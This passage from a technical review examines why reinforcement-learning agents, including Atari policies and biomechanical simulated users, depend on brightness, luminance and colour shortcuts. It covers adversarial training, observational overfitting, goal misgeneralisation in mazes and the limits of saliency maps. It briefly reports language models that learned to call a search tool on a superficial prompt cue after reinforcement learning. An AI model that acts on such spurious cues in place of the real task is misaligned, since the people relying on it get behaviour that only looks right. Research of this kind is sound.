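F_ŝ(u, v) = α F_s(u, v) for all other frequencies

A pure brightness shift changes only the lowest frequency. A contrast change multiplies the amplitude of every frequency by the same factor, but most of an ordinary image's energy is at low frequencies, so most of the change is at low frequencies too.

If every pixel in a patch gets brighter by 8, the output of a filter that averages the patch also rises by 8, but the output stays the same if a fine pattern adds 8 to half of the pixels and subtracts 8 from the rest. A network can therefore become insensitive to fine patterns of pixel noise by averaging more, while remaining fully sensitive to brightness shifts.

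The SA-DDQN penalty covers low frequencies as well as high ones, since the allowed frames include a uniform shift of one grey level. Its bias toward high frequencies arises because ordinary networks are most vulnerable to fine patterns. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found this in image classifiers, which don't use reinforcement learning. Adversarial training made the classifiers less sensitive to high frequencies and more dependent on low ones. On the most severe contrast change, it lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. With noise added only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

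Korkmaz found similar evidence for Atari agents in the 2021 experiments by calculating the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For the adversarially trained agents, these perturbations were concentrated at lower frequencies than for ordinary agents. They were also within the one-level limit, so SA-DDQN did not fully protect its agents even against changes that small.

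Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because two changes with the same frequencies can affect a network differently. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The classifier became more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

### Does adversarial training make brightness sensitivity worse?

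Korkmaz found that brightness offsets (β) from 3.1 to 20, or about 1% to 8% of full brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, had an impact close to 1 on an adversarially trained policy but a negligible effect on an ordinary one. This result is hard to generalise because the text doesn't specify the game or the training method.

The same paper's direct comparison at fixed settings is much less clear.

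| Game | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist (α 1.2, β 40) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pong (α 1.7, β 40) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SA-DDQN did slightly better than ordinary training in BankHeist, and all the Pong agents collapsed. These results don't contradict the ones for smaller offsets, because Korkmaz reused the settings that had already broken the ordinary agents. When nearly every agent fails, a test can't show which fails first. The smaller offsets are more informative about that, but one comparison isn't enough to show that adversarial training generally makes agents more fragile.

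An independent test by Sun and colleagues suggests the opposite. They applied a brightness and contrast change to an ordinary Q-learning agent and to SA-DQN, a close relative of SA-DDQN. In Pong, the ordinary agent's score dropped from 21 to −21, which confirms Korkmaz's basic finding, but SA-DQN still scored 11. Since 21 is the highest possible score, the impact on SA-DQN was at most 0.24. The scores were much closer in Freeway, at 23 for the ordinary agent and 25 for SA-DQN. Scores did not vary across runs for either agent in either game, so the repeated runs probably add little evidence beyond a single run.

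As a control, the experiment also used a diffusion model, trained only on clean data, to reconstruct each original frame from the altered one and the recent history. When the agent acted on these reconstructions, it scored 20 in Pong. The altered frames and recent history therefore still contained nearly everything needed to play well, and the ordinary agent's performance collapsed because of overfitting.

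The two papers may disagree about Pong because their agents or their values of α and β differ. The evidence so far suggests that adversarial training is an unreliable defence against brightness changes, but not that it generally makes these changes more harmful.

### Do other Atari agents have the same weakness?

Korkmaz's main results cover five games and one older learning method, with settings that differ from game to game, so they don't establish a typical threshold at which policies fail. The JamesBond agent broke at an offset of 20 with slightly reduced contrast, while the ordinary policy in the brightness comparison hardly reacted to offsets up to 20.

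In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recoloured parts of Atari games by editing the console's memory. Their PPO agents receive greyscale frames, so a new colour reaches them only as a change in grey level. Turning the player's character red in Boxing lowered the score from 99 to −1, and a new colour scheme in Riverraid lowered it from 16,186 to 368. In Breakout, the agent scored 413 when all the blocks were red, compared with 391 in the original colours, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red.

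The recolouring differs from Korkmaz's test because it affects particular objects and can change which of two regions is brighter. It could also give an object nearly the same grey level as its background, leaving the agent barely able to see it. Human players improved on both the Boxing and the red-ball Breakout variants, but they played in colour, so their success doesn't show that the objects were still visible in the agents' greyscale frames.

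## What happens when the target, background and distractors have different luminances?

Recolouring one object in an Atari game can make an agent fail, but this may happen because the new colour hides the object rather than because the agent overfitted to the old one. Selder and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by training a separate agent for each combination of grey levels. The platform-game filter tests lacked this control.

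The 247 simulated users learned to point at and follow targets at every combination of target and background luminance when nothing else was in view. Contrast mattered when there was a static distractor, but much less when the distractor moved. When the grey levels changed after training, the simulated users did best if the target was still darker than its surroundings, or still brighter, as it had been in training. Those trained on a black target against a black background had the best scores in training and the worst after a change. Their high training scores are odd, because such a target should be invisible.

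### How a simulated user works

Designers usually test new interfaces on people, but simulated users can take their place. In the workshop paper *Mind & Motion* (2025), Fleig, Fischer and colleagues propose using simulated users to compare the performance and ergonomics of interfaces, and to guide interfaces that adapt to their users.

*Breathing Life Into Biomechanical User Models* (Ikkala, Fischer et al., 2022) introduced User-in-the-Box, the open-source framework used for the 247 agents. Its arm has 26 muscles and can move in five independent ways. A fixed camera near head height supplies the image. The policy also receives signals from the body, including joint angles and speeds, muscle activations and fingertip position. During training, it raises or lowers each muscle's activation 20 times per second.

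In the pointing task, a sphere appears in front of the agent, which has four seconds to bring its fingertip inside and keep it there for half a second. The reward at each step is

- 8 − δ when the agent completes the half second
- −δ while the fingertip is inside the sphere
- (e^(−10d) − 1)/10 − δ otherwise

Here *d* is the distance from the fingertip to the sphere's surface, and δ is an effort penalty, the sum of the squared muscle signals. With *d* in metres, a distance of 10 centimetres lowers the reward by 0.063 per step, and 50 centimetres lowers it by 0.099. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it can't use the reward to find the target during a trial.

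In the tracking task, the sphere moves for ten seconds and the reward is −d − δ. Ikkala and colleagues' original pointing agent hit 1,395 of 1,400 targets and took 0.69 seconds per target on average, so the framework can produce nearly perfect pointing.

### The training and test conditions

In the study by Selder and colleagues, the task-relevant objects are the target and the arm, which share one grey level. Changing the target's luminance therefore also changes the arm's, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

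Some agents trained without a distractor, and others trained with either a static distractor of the same shape as the target or one that moved along a sine wave. In tracking, the distractor mirrored the target's motion and stayed at least twice the object's radius away. In all conditions with a distractor, the background stayed at 0.25, and some of the tested grey levels were close to that value.

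Each pointing agent trained with PPO for 14 million steps, and each tracking agent for 25 million. Training one agent takes 12 hours of computing, so the full set would take almost 3,000 hours.

Each pointing agent was then tested on 20 trials, with targets at random positions in a 30 by 30 centimetre square, 55 centimetres in front of it. Every trial started with the arm hanging down. Tracking was measured as the average distance between the fingertip and the centre of the target over ten seconds, so lower is better. The robustness tests used the same measures on combinations of grey levels absent from the agent's training.

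### Contrast matters most with a static distractor

The table gives the results for agents tested on their own training luminances.

| Condition | Pointing | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 70–100% success, best when target and background are similar | Little variation, black on black best |
| Static distractor | Worse as target and distractor become more alike | Same pattern, but needs higher contrast than pointing |
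| Moving distractor | Luminance makes almost no difference | Luminance matters little, high contrast helps slightly |

The drop in performance with a static distractor comes from missing information in the image, not overfitting. If the target and distractor both have a luminance of 0.5, swapping them leaves the image unchanged because they have the same shape, so no policy could tell from a single frame which one to touch. As their luminances move apart, the image begins to contain the missing information and, as expected, performance improves.

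Without a distractor, pointing scores were highest when the target and background had similar grey levels, even though a person would find a target easier to hit when it stands out. White on white was an exception, with success as low as 70%.

Even so, changing the luminance had a smaller effect than a bad reward function. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained pointing agents with different rewards in the same framework. Success stayed below 25% when the reward lacked either the bonus for hitting the target or the distance term. With both, it was nearly perfect for most versions of the effort penalty. If a simulated user performs poorly, it is therefore probably better to check the reward before the colours.

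### Can motion replace luminance as a cue?

In the pointing task, the target stays still, so if one of two identical balls moves, it is the distractor. An agent that detects this movement can tell the balls apart without a difference in luminance. Detecting movement requires more than one frame, so Selder and colleagues gave agents a 0.1-second buffer in what they call moving conditions and a single frame in static ones.

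Pointing agents with a moving distractor also received more visual information than those with a static one, which complicates the comparison. The extra information helps identify the target only if something moves, so motion remains the likely explanation, but agents with the same buffer and a static distractor would have been a better control.

The explanation fits tracking less well. In that task the target moves even when the distractor doesn't, so motion should separate the two, yet the agents still needed high contrast. The paper doesn't make clear whether these agents received the frame buffer. If a static distractor counted as a static condition, they received only one frame and had no motion cue. If they did receive the buffer, the motion cue was available but helped less than in pointing.

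In the tracking task, the moving distractor may also have given agents a cue unrelated to motion. The task's illustration shows the distractor to the right of the target. If it always stayed on that side, an agent could follow the ball on the left, whatever its luminance. Selder and colleagues don't say whether the sides varied.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) provide some further evidence that agents can identify objects without relying on colour. They trained agents on versions of the game Pong with two balls, one white and one yellow, then gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two. The agents kept preferring the same ball when the balls swapped colours, so they must have told the balls apart in another way, probably by their movement. However, pure yellow has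 a relative luminance of 0.93, close to white's 1, so the swap hardly tests whether the agents depend on luminance.

### Keeping the luminance ordering helps

Without distractors, agents learned both tasks at every combination of luminances, so an agent that fails on a combination it did not see in training has overfitted.

In the pointing task, agents transferred best to new luminance pairs when the target remained darker or brighter than the background, as it had been in training. Preserving this order mattered more than matching the exact values. Selder and colleagues found the same tendency in the tracking task and in the relation between target and distractor luminances.

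A plausible reason is the way convolutional filters respond to edges. A filter that subtracts the luminance on the left of an edge from the luminance on the right gives a positive output when the right side is brighter and a negative output when it is darker. If later layers have learned to find the target's edge from positive outputs, reversing the luminances gives them negative ones instead. Making both regions somewhat brighter may change the size of the output but not its sign.

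The ordering effect also partly reflects how far the test luminances are from the training ones. Suppose an agent trains with a target at 0.25 on a background of 0.75 and is tested on every other pair of different values from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The changes in target and background luminance total 0.44 on average for pairs that keep the target darker than the background, and 1.0 for pairs that reverse the order. The reversed pairs would be harder even for an agent that responded only to the size of the change.

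A fairer comparison would match the distances. On a background of 0.25, targets at 0 and 0.5 are both 0.75 away from the training pair, but only the target at 0 keeps the training order, with the target darker than the background. Selder and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the order itself.

Keeping the same order of luminances is not enough for a policy to keep working, since the change that broke Korkmaz's JamesBond agent preserved that order. In the study of simulated users, agents with distractors also failed when the target's luminance moved too far from its training value, although changes to the distractor's luminance often did little harm.

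Beylier and colleagues found a similar difference between elements in the Atari game Breakout. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to a network's output. The bricks accounted for about 60% of total saliency in agents trained by two forms of Q-learning, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C, another method that adjusts the policy directly. Recolouring the bricks eliminated nearly all of the Q-learning agents' performance but had almost no effect on the other agents. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

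This agrees with the result that PPO agents could play Breakout with red blocks but not with a red paddle and ball. The drop in performance depends on which element changes and how much the policy relies on it, so the number of altered pixels predicts it poorly.

### How can an agent hit a black target on a black background?

Agents trained with black objects on a black background did best in both tasks but were the least robust, and minor changes in luminance made their pointing success collapse. If the objects and background were both pure black, every pixel would be 0 wherever the target was, so either the agents found targets without seeing them or something made the targets visible.

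An agent can succeed at the pointing task without seeing anything. The original task uses spheres with radii from 5 to 15 centimetres, which are large compared with a 30 by 30 centimetre square. If the new study kept those sizes, a fingertip held at the centre of the square would be inside the target in 38% of trials. Visiting the centres of the four quarters of the square would raise this to about 87%. At the original agent's pace of 0.69 seconds per target, four stops would take about 2.8 seconds, leaving over a second to lift the arm.

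An agent could do better still if it also received the original task's counter, which measures how long the fingertip has been inside the target. It could sweep its finger through the square and stop as soon as the counter began to rise. The body signals would provide the finger's position and direction. Selder and colleagues don't mention whether their agents received the counter.

Related evidence suggests that body signals can substitute for vision. Beylier and colleagues studied a User-in-the-Box task in which the agent presses one of four coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in place, the policy relied more on body signals than on the image. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres gave significantly more weight to the visible buttons, but performed much worse.

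Black-on-black agents had the smallest average distance to the target in the tracking task, which a search without vision can't explain. In the original version of the task, the target follows a mixture of five sine waves with random sizes, speeds and phases, and there is no counter. A policy without information about the target's position could do little better than hold its finger near the middle. Unless the new version added some other signal, the agents must have located the target from the image.

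Selder and colleagues' agents may have used depth to find the target. Ikkala and colleagues used a camera that records both colour and distance, but gave their pointing and tracking agents only the distance image because the tasks didn't require colour. A black sphere in front of a black wall is visible in such an image. If Selder and colleagues added grey levels and kept the depth channel, this would explain how their agents succeeded in both tasks.

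It would also help explain why they then failed so easily. During training, the update to each first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel values that the weight multiplies. If a grey channel is always 0, its weights receive no updates and keep their random starting values. A slightly brighter background would then send arbitrary signals into a network that had not been trained on them. However, Selder and colleagues describe the input as greyscale images and mention no depth channel.

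The other possible source is shading. In computer graphics, the colour of a surface and the shine on it are often separate settings. The lighting equation in Web3D Consortium's *Extensible 3D (X3D)*, a standard for three-dimensional graphics, adds a highlight of the form

I × S × (cos θ)^(128k)

*I* is the intensity of the light, *S* the brightness of the surface's highlights and *k* its shininess. The angle θ is 0 where the surface reflects the light straight at the camera, as a mirror would. The surface's main colour doesn't appear in this term, so a black ball can have a bright spot.

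User-in-the-Box runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo, which has similar settings. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists highlight strength and shininess separately from a material's colour, and the light attached to the camera has its own highlight setting. ROS's *Struct MjcfMaterial*, which documents another program that reads MuJoCo files, gives a default of 0.5 for both highlight strength and shininess. With those values and a light of intensity 1, the black ball would have a grey level of 0.5 at the centre of the highlight, 0.19 where θ is 10° and 0.01 where it is 20°.

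A small bright spot on a background of zeros would be easy to find, but an agent that relied on it would fail on a grey background. Selder and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut, in which the agent treats any non-zero pixel as an object. Shading could also explain why white on white was harder, since a highlight on a surface already at 1 would clip and disappear. However, the scenes in the study may not have had highlights.

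The framework's public description doesn't explain why these agents succeed. In *User-in-the-Box*, a configuration file determines which senses each simulated user has, and the list of unfinished work includes "cameras, lighting". Selder and colleagues have released all 247 agents, and a single black-on-black frame and the list of inputs would probably be enough to find the explanation, but their paper reports no such check.

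### How reliable are the results?

The pointing scores are imprecise because each comes from only 20 trials. For an agent that succeeds in 70% of them, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. For their 2025 study of reward functions, Selder and colleagues tested each policy on 50 pointing trials, which would reduce the standard error to about 6 points. The 1,400 trials that Ikkala and colleagues ran would reduce it to about 1 point.

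The range from 70% to 100% therefore exaggerates the true differences between agents, at least somewhat. If 25 agents all had a true success rate of 90%, on average three of them would score a perfect 20 out of 20, and there would be a one in four chance that at least one scored 14 or lower. Trends across many agents, such as the decline at low contrast with a static distractor, are more trustworthy than the score of any one combination. Chance in the trials also can't explain a collapse from nearly perfect pointing.

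More trials would not remove the differences between training runs. Selder and colleagues repeated their first pointing experiments, which varied the target and background, with three random starting points. They found minimal deviations and trained most of the remaining agents only once. But those experiments had no distractor and were among the easier conditions, so they are weak evidence of how much runs would vary in the harder ones. In the platform game, some runs apparently never learned the task. If each combination is trained only once, a failed run would look like an effect of luminance.

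Training length could also matter. Ikkala and colleagues needed 40 to 80 million steps for their first three tasks, and the reward study used 50 million for pointing and tracking. The shorter runs of 14 and 25 million steps may be enough for the smaller target area, and Selder and colleagues found that they sufficed for convergence. But some luminances may be faster to learn than others, in which case longer training would narrow the differences in performance.

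All the agents used the same kind of vision network and saw only greyscale images. The distractors had a fixed size, shape and pattern of movement. The results may differ with another network, and they don't show how an agent would respond to two colours of equal luminance.

### Testing dark and light themes

A robot's policy should usually ignore changes in brightness, but luminance is part of an interface's design. A team might want to know whether people select buttons faster in a dark theme, with light buttons on a dark background, or in a light theme, with dark buttons on a light background.

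Training one simulated user on the dark theme and testing it on both would bias the comparison against the light theme. Switching themes reverses the luminance ordering, so the agent might fail in the light theme even if people found it just as easy to use. Training a separate agent for each theme avoids this problem, but Selder and colleagues warn that an interface with a pure black background could still appear more usable merely because black suits the agent's training.

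In the extreme black-on-black case, a designer who took the result at face value would choose buttons that people can't see. If the agent relied on depth, it was using distance information that doesn't depend on the buttons' colour. Designers would therefore have to check which inputs a simulated user receives before relying on it to evaluate a colour scheme.

Making the agent completely insensitive to luminance would not solve this. People find low-contrast text and buttons harder to use, and an agent that ignored contrast could not detect that problem. A useful simulated user would have to perform worse at roughly the contrasts where people do. Selder and colleagues did not test human participants, and they describe a comparison with human perception as a particularly important next step.

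In the meantime, they advise against relying on any simulated user trained with a single visual configuration, and recommend testing each agent under at least a few luminances before drawing conclusions about an interface. Testing more luminances and running several hundred trials per theme instead of 20 both take little compute compared with training, since they only require more trials with an existing agent.

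They also recommend training with mid-range greys rather than only pure black or white. The evidence for avoiding black is strong, because black-trained agents failed after minor changes in several conditions. The case for mid-range greys is weaker. With distractors, the most robust agents were trained with objects close to the background's luminance of 0.25, a fairly dark grey. A mid-grey also has a built-in advantage in these tests because no other value is more than 0.5 away from it, while white is 1 away from black.

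Training one agent on several luminances might work better than choosing a single safe grey. Selder and colleagues mention this option but did not test it, and they expect it could lengthen training.

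## Why does training on reward favour brightness and colour cues?

Training on reward gives the same credit to every cue that leads to the right actions, so it does not single out brightness or colour. When a simulator always draws a scene in the same way, the target's exact pixel value is as reliable a cue as its shape or movement. Which cue a policy uses depends on the network, its random starting weights and what it learns first. A cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task depends on is called a shortcut.

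Simplified control problems and maze experiments with coloured objects support this account well. The evidence for luminance is less direct, and the main explanation for the fragility of agents trained on black has not yet been tested.

### Equal rewards leave the choice of cue open

Suppose an agent has to touch a white ball on a black background. One policy moves towards white pixels and another towards round outlines. If they choose the same action on every training image, they collect the same return:

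J(white-pixel policy) = J(round-outline policy)

As long as the ball stays white, a policy that relies on its brightness earns as much reward as one that does not, so the rewards do not push PPO or Q-learning towards the second policy. The difference appears only when the ball turns grey. Researchers call such a problem underspecified because several policies fit the training conditions equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Imitation learning has the same weakness, since both policies would reproduce the demonstrated actions.

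A fixed renderer makes pixel value an unusually reliable cue. A camera records a white ball at many values over a day, while a simulator can give it a value of exactly 1 across millions of frames. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) suggests that this reliability matters, although its agents were language models, not image-based policies. After reinforcement learning, they called a search tool on maths problems in response to a superficial cue in the prompt. The habit was clear when the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training examples, and largely absent at 70% or below. It is unknown whether images have a similar threshold, but a single fixed renderer corresponds to a 100% match.

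Small errors also add up over an episode. An image classifier labels each picture separately, but an agent's actions interact over long periods, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. In the platform game, the character can lose only about ten of its 500 steps and still succeed. If each wrong action cost one step and errors were independent, a policy with a 1% error rate would succeed in about 99% of episodes, and one with a 3% error rate in just over 10%. Real errors can be worse, because a character that fails to jump at an obstacle may keep receiving the same image and repeating the mistake.

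### Observational overfitting

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "observational overfitting" for when an agent overfits to properties of its observations that are irrelevant to how the underlying world works. The paper's opening example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the agent was rewarded for moving right. The agent trained on 47 levels until its reward reached 5,000, and was tested on 11 unseen levels.

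Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen. These numbers change as the character advances, so the agent can use them to track how far through a familiar level it is. Song and colleagues found that an agent shown only the scoreboard still reached a training reward of 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one, gains of 8% and 11%. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

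The scoreboard explains only a small part of the overfitting, since even the improved agents earned only about a quarter of their training reward on new levels. Those levels also had different layouts, and the maps highlighted clouds and background textures as well as the scoreboard. Still, the agent that saw only the scoreboard raised its reward substantially without seeing the character or the obstacles.

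Song and colleagues also studied a case simple enough for algebra. The observation has two parts, both of which contain the full state *s* in coded form. The code in the first part is the same in every level, and the code in the second changes. If the best action is P*s*, where P is a fixed matrix, a policy trained on one level can take any share α of its answer from the first part and the rest from the second:

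a = α P s + (1 − α) P s = P s

In the training levels, every value of α gives the same action and reward. In a new level, the policy decodes the second part as some other state *s′* and outputs α P*s* + (1 − α) P*s′* instead, so only α = 1 gives the right action in every level.

Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights, changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so it strengthens the weights on both relevant and irrelevant inputs. For example, if an input shows the same number *x* twice and the right answer is *x*, two weights that start at 0 both end at 0.5. Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step version of the problem they studied, gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves a generalisation gap. In simulations of longer problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

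Networks with more parameters did not necessarily overfit more. In one test, the policies saw only the part of the observation that changes between levels, so they could succeed only by memorising. A network with about 600,000 parameters memorised 30 levels, while a network with 823,000 parameters and more layers couldn't memorise even two. The network's structure therefore affects which solutions training finds, even when all of them would earn the same reward.

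Overfitting to luminance is harder to prevent than the overfitting Song and colleagues studied. They kept the irrelevant inputs in a separate part of the observation, so penalising the weights on those inputs would be enough to solve the problem. A target's grey level can't be separated in this way, because the same pixels also show where the target is.

### Two ways to find a bright target

The following example is illustrative and does not describe any trained network. An image has 120 columns, numbered 0 to 119, and 80 rows. The target is 5 pixels wide and 20 high, so it covers 100 pixels. It is centred on column 90, and its pixels have a value of 1. All other pixels are black.

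One way to find the target is to average the column numbers *x*, weighting each pixel by its value *o*:

position = Σ x o / Σ o

On black, the background adds nothing, and the answer is 9,000/100 = 90. If the background rises to 0.25, its 9,500 pixels have a combined weight of 2,375, against 100 for the target. The answer becomes

(140,550 + 9,000) / (2,375 + 100) ≈ 60.4

which is close to the middle of the image. Even a background of 0.01, which a person could hardly tell from black, moves the answer to 75. Each background pixel contributes very little, but there are 95 of them for every target pixel.

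A network could even skip the division. During training the pixel values always add up to 100, so multiplying each value by x/100 and adding the results gives the same answer in one step. This shortcut also fails when the target itself changes, giving column 45 with the target at 0.5 on black.

The other way to locate the target is to slide a filter over the image that subtracts the average of the surroundings from the average of a target-sized patch, and choose the position with the highest output. Because the filter's weights add up to zero, a uniform brightness change doesn't affect its output unless pixel values clip, and a contrast change only scales it. If the target becomes darker than the background, the output at the target turns negative and the highest output is somewhere else.

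Both methods find column 90 in every training image, so reward can't favour the second. The filter's behaviour fits Selder and colleagues' finding that simulated users coped best when the luminance ordering stayed the same. It doesn't prove that their agents' networks work this way, because they tested behaviour and did not report what the networks' filters compute.

More generally, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) conclude from theoretical work in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that the most important factor in the generalization gap is the distance between a network's internal representations in training and in testing. In the example, raising the background to 0.25 moves the brightness average by almost 30 columns but leaves the filter's output unchanged.

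### Do black-trained agents treat every non-zero pixel as an object?

Selder and colleagues offer a possible but untested explanation for why black backgrounds led to high scores and poor robustness. The agent might treat pixels with a value of zero as background and all others as part of an object, which is easier to learn than detecting edges. On a grey background, every pixel would then count as part of an object.

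The table shows where three methods would locate the target after training on a white target on a black background. The non-zero method averages the column positions of all pixels with values above 0.

| Test image | Brightness average | Non-zero pixels | Patch minus surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0.5, background 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Target 1, background 0.01 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 90 |
| Target 1, background 0.25 | 60.4 | 59.5 | 90 |
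| Target 0.25, background 1 | 59.3 | 59.5 | Misses the target |

A non-zero rule and a brightness average both collapse after a minor change to the background, so the collapse alone isn't evidence for the non-zero rule over the average. The average is arguably more plausible because it needs no sharp threshold. The output of a convolutional network changes continuously with its input, so the network would need very large weights to treat 0.01 completely differently from 0.

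Black targets on black backgrounds are a serious problem for the proposal, because the rule could work there only if something such as a surface highlight made the target visible. Agents trained with black objects on a background of 0.25 were also fragile, and in that case the rule would have to be reversed, so that a value of zero marked the object.

### Easy cues and early cues

A policy may earn the same reward whichever cue it uses, but networks learn some cues more easily than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this in networks trained on labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning. They first found that a linear classifier could read colour most easily from the upper layers of an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture.

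Colour was still easier to read from the network than shape after training. When both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than before training.

A network can also favour a simple cue over a more reliable one. In a test with strings of ones and zeros, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network a simple cue and a complex one that required combining several inputs. The network relied more on the simple cue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the complex cue. A pixel's value is about the simplest cue in an image, so similar behaviour in a visuomotor policy would not be surprising.

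In one reinforcement-learning study, however, shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes in small mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs. Black had the least influence of all the features, possibly because the walls were also black.

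The difference in results may come from how hard the shapes were to recognise. Hermann and Lampinen rotated their shapes by up to 45 degrees, while each maze object was a low-resolution picture that filled a single 16 by 16 pixel cell. A filter can match a fixed picture more easily than a rotated shape. Which cue is easiest therefore depends on the images, and networks don't have a universal preference for colour over shape.

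Brown and Young's mathematical model shows how an easy cue can crowd out another. The model gives each object a value equal to the sum of the values of its features, and training raises these until the total is high enough for the agent to pursue the goal reliably. If all features start at 0 and don't affect each other, feature *i* ends up with the share

k_i / Σ k_j

of the total, where k_i is its learning rate. If colour has four times the learning rate of shape, it ends up with 80% of the value and shape with 20%. Learning then stops, because the agent already reaches the goal.

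In the experiments, agents learned less about a new feature when they had already learned to value another. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a related effect in image classifiers, which relied less on shortcuts when simple cues such as texture did not become too reliable early in training. But the order of training may be a secondary factor for the maze agents, since a version of Brown and Young's model that ignored order predicted their choices almost as well as the full model.

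### The same training can produce different preferences

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a maze. They trained the agents in groups whose members differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on.

In earlier work, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went to the gem, apparently because they responded more to colour than to shape. But shrinking the images for the network had made the line invisible in about half of the mazes, and the gem in only a fifth. To investigate this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze that used pure colours and kept both objects visible to the agent at all times.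 A trained agent reached a goal in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement.

A pure yellow pixel is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue one. On a black background, an agent can therefore use either the red or the green channel to find a yellow line, and it earns the same reward either way. When 100 agents trained to find the yellow line had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

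The agents' preference for green over red also explained 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

The remaining 44% is unlikely to be test noise, because each agent faced 1,000 mazes, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Some agents also seem to have learned about shape. One preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem.

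Relative luminance can't explain the even split. Green has a relative luminance of 0.72 and red only 0.21, so agents that looked for the brighter object by that measure would have chosen green. The network receives three separate colour channels, and each line has the same value of 255 in its own channel.

The channel explanation also clearly fails in one case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel. They expected this to remove the ambiguity, but the agents again split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers have no explanation for this.

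One study trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 tests to look for rare behaviour. Two agents seemed to ignore blue, since they did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. Another did worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

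A search through thousands of results will always find some oddities, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one of theirs as a statistical artefact. Strong preferences over 1,000 mazes are harder to explain that way. Ten training runs, the number per condition in the platform-game benchmark, would have only about a 2% chance of including an agent of a kind that occurs once in 512. Similar training scores across a few seeds are therefore weak evidence that the agents use the same cues.

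### What can saliency maps show?

Saliency maps may show which cue an agent uses. Some methods calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the network's output, and others blur or cover part of the image and measure the effect on the output. Beylier and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. In the simplest version, if two inputs contribute 3 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 10, they receive relevances of 6 and 4.

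Beylier and colleagues add up the relevance within each object, average it over 50 frames, and repeat this throughout training. The frames stay the same, so any change in relevance must come from the network's weights. This shows when an agent starts to depend on an object, which the score alone can't show. In Breakout, relevance moved from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores improved noticeably. For the two Q-learning methods, it later shifted back to the bricks, which Beylier and colleagues trace partly to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that these methods learn from repeatedly.

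A map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. It could highlight a white ball equally strongly whether the network used its brightness, outline or position.

Some maps could also mislead readers about a black background. In the brightness-average example, every black pixel contributes exactly 0, so a map based on contributions would highlight only the target, even though lightening the background breaks the method. A map based on tiny pixel changes would show this sensitivity. Beylier and colleagues avoid the problem in the first layer by dividing relevance according to the squared weights, regardless of pixel values.

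Atrey and colleagues tested how far saliency maps can explain an agent's behaviour. They found 46 published claims about agents based on such maps, only three of which had been followed up with further experiments. They then ran their own experiments on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps often highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score in four ways lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The agent depended on the score, but the score's saliency gave little indication of which changes would lower reward the most.

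Blüml and colleagues describe another example from earlier work, in which a Pong agent estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which moves up and down with the ball. Researchers discovered this by hiding the opponent or changing its movement, after which the agent's performance dropped. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were following everything relevant.

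### Experiments that would test the explanation

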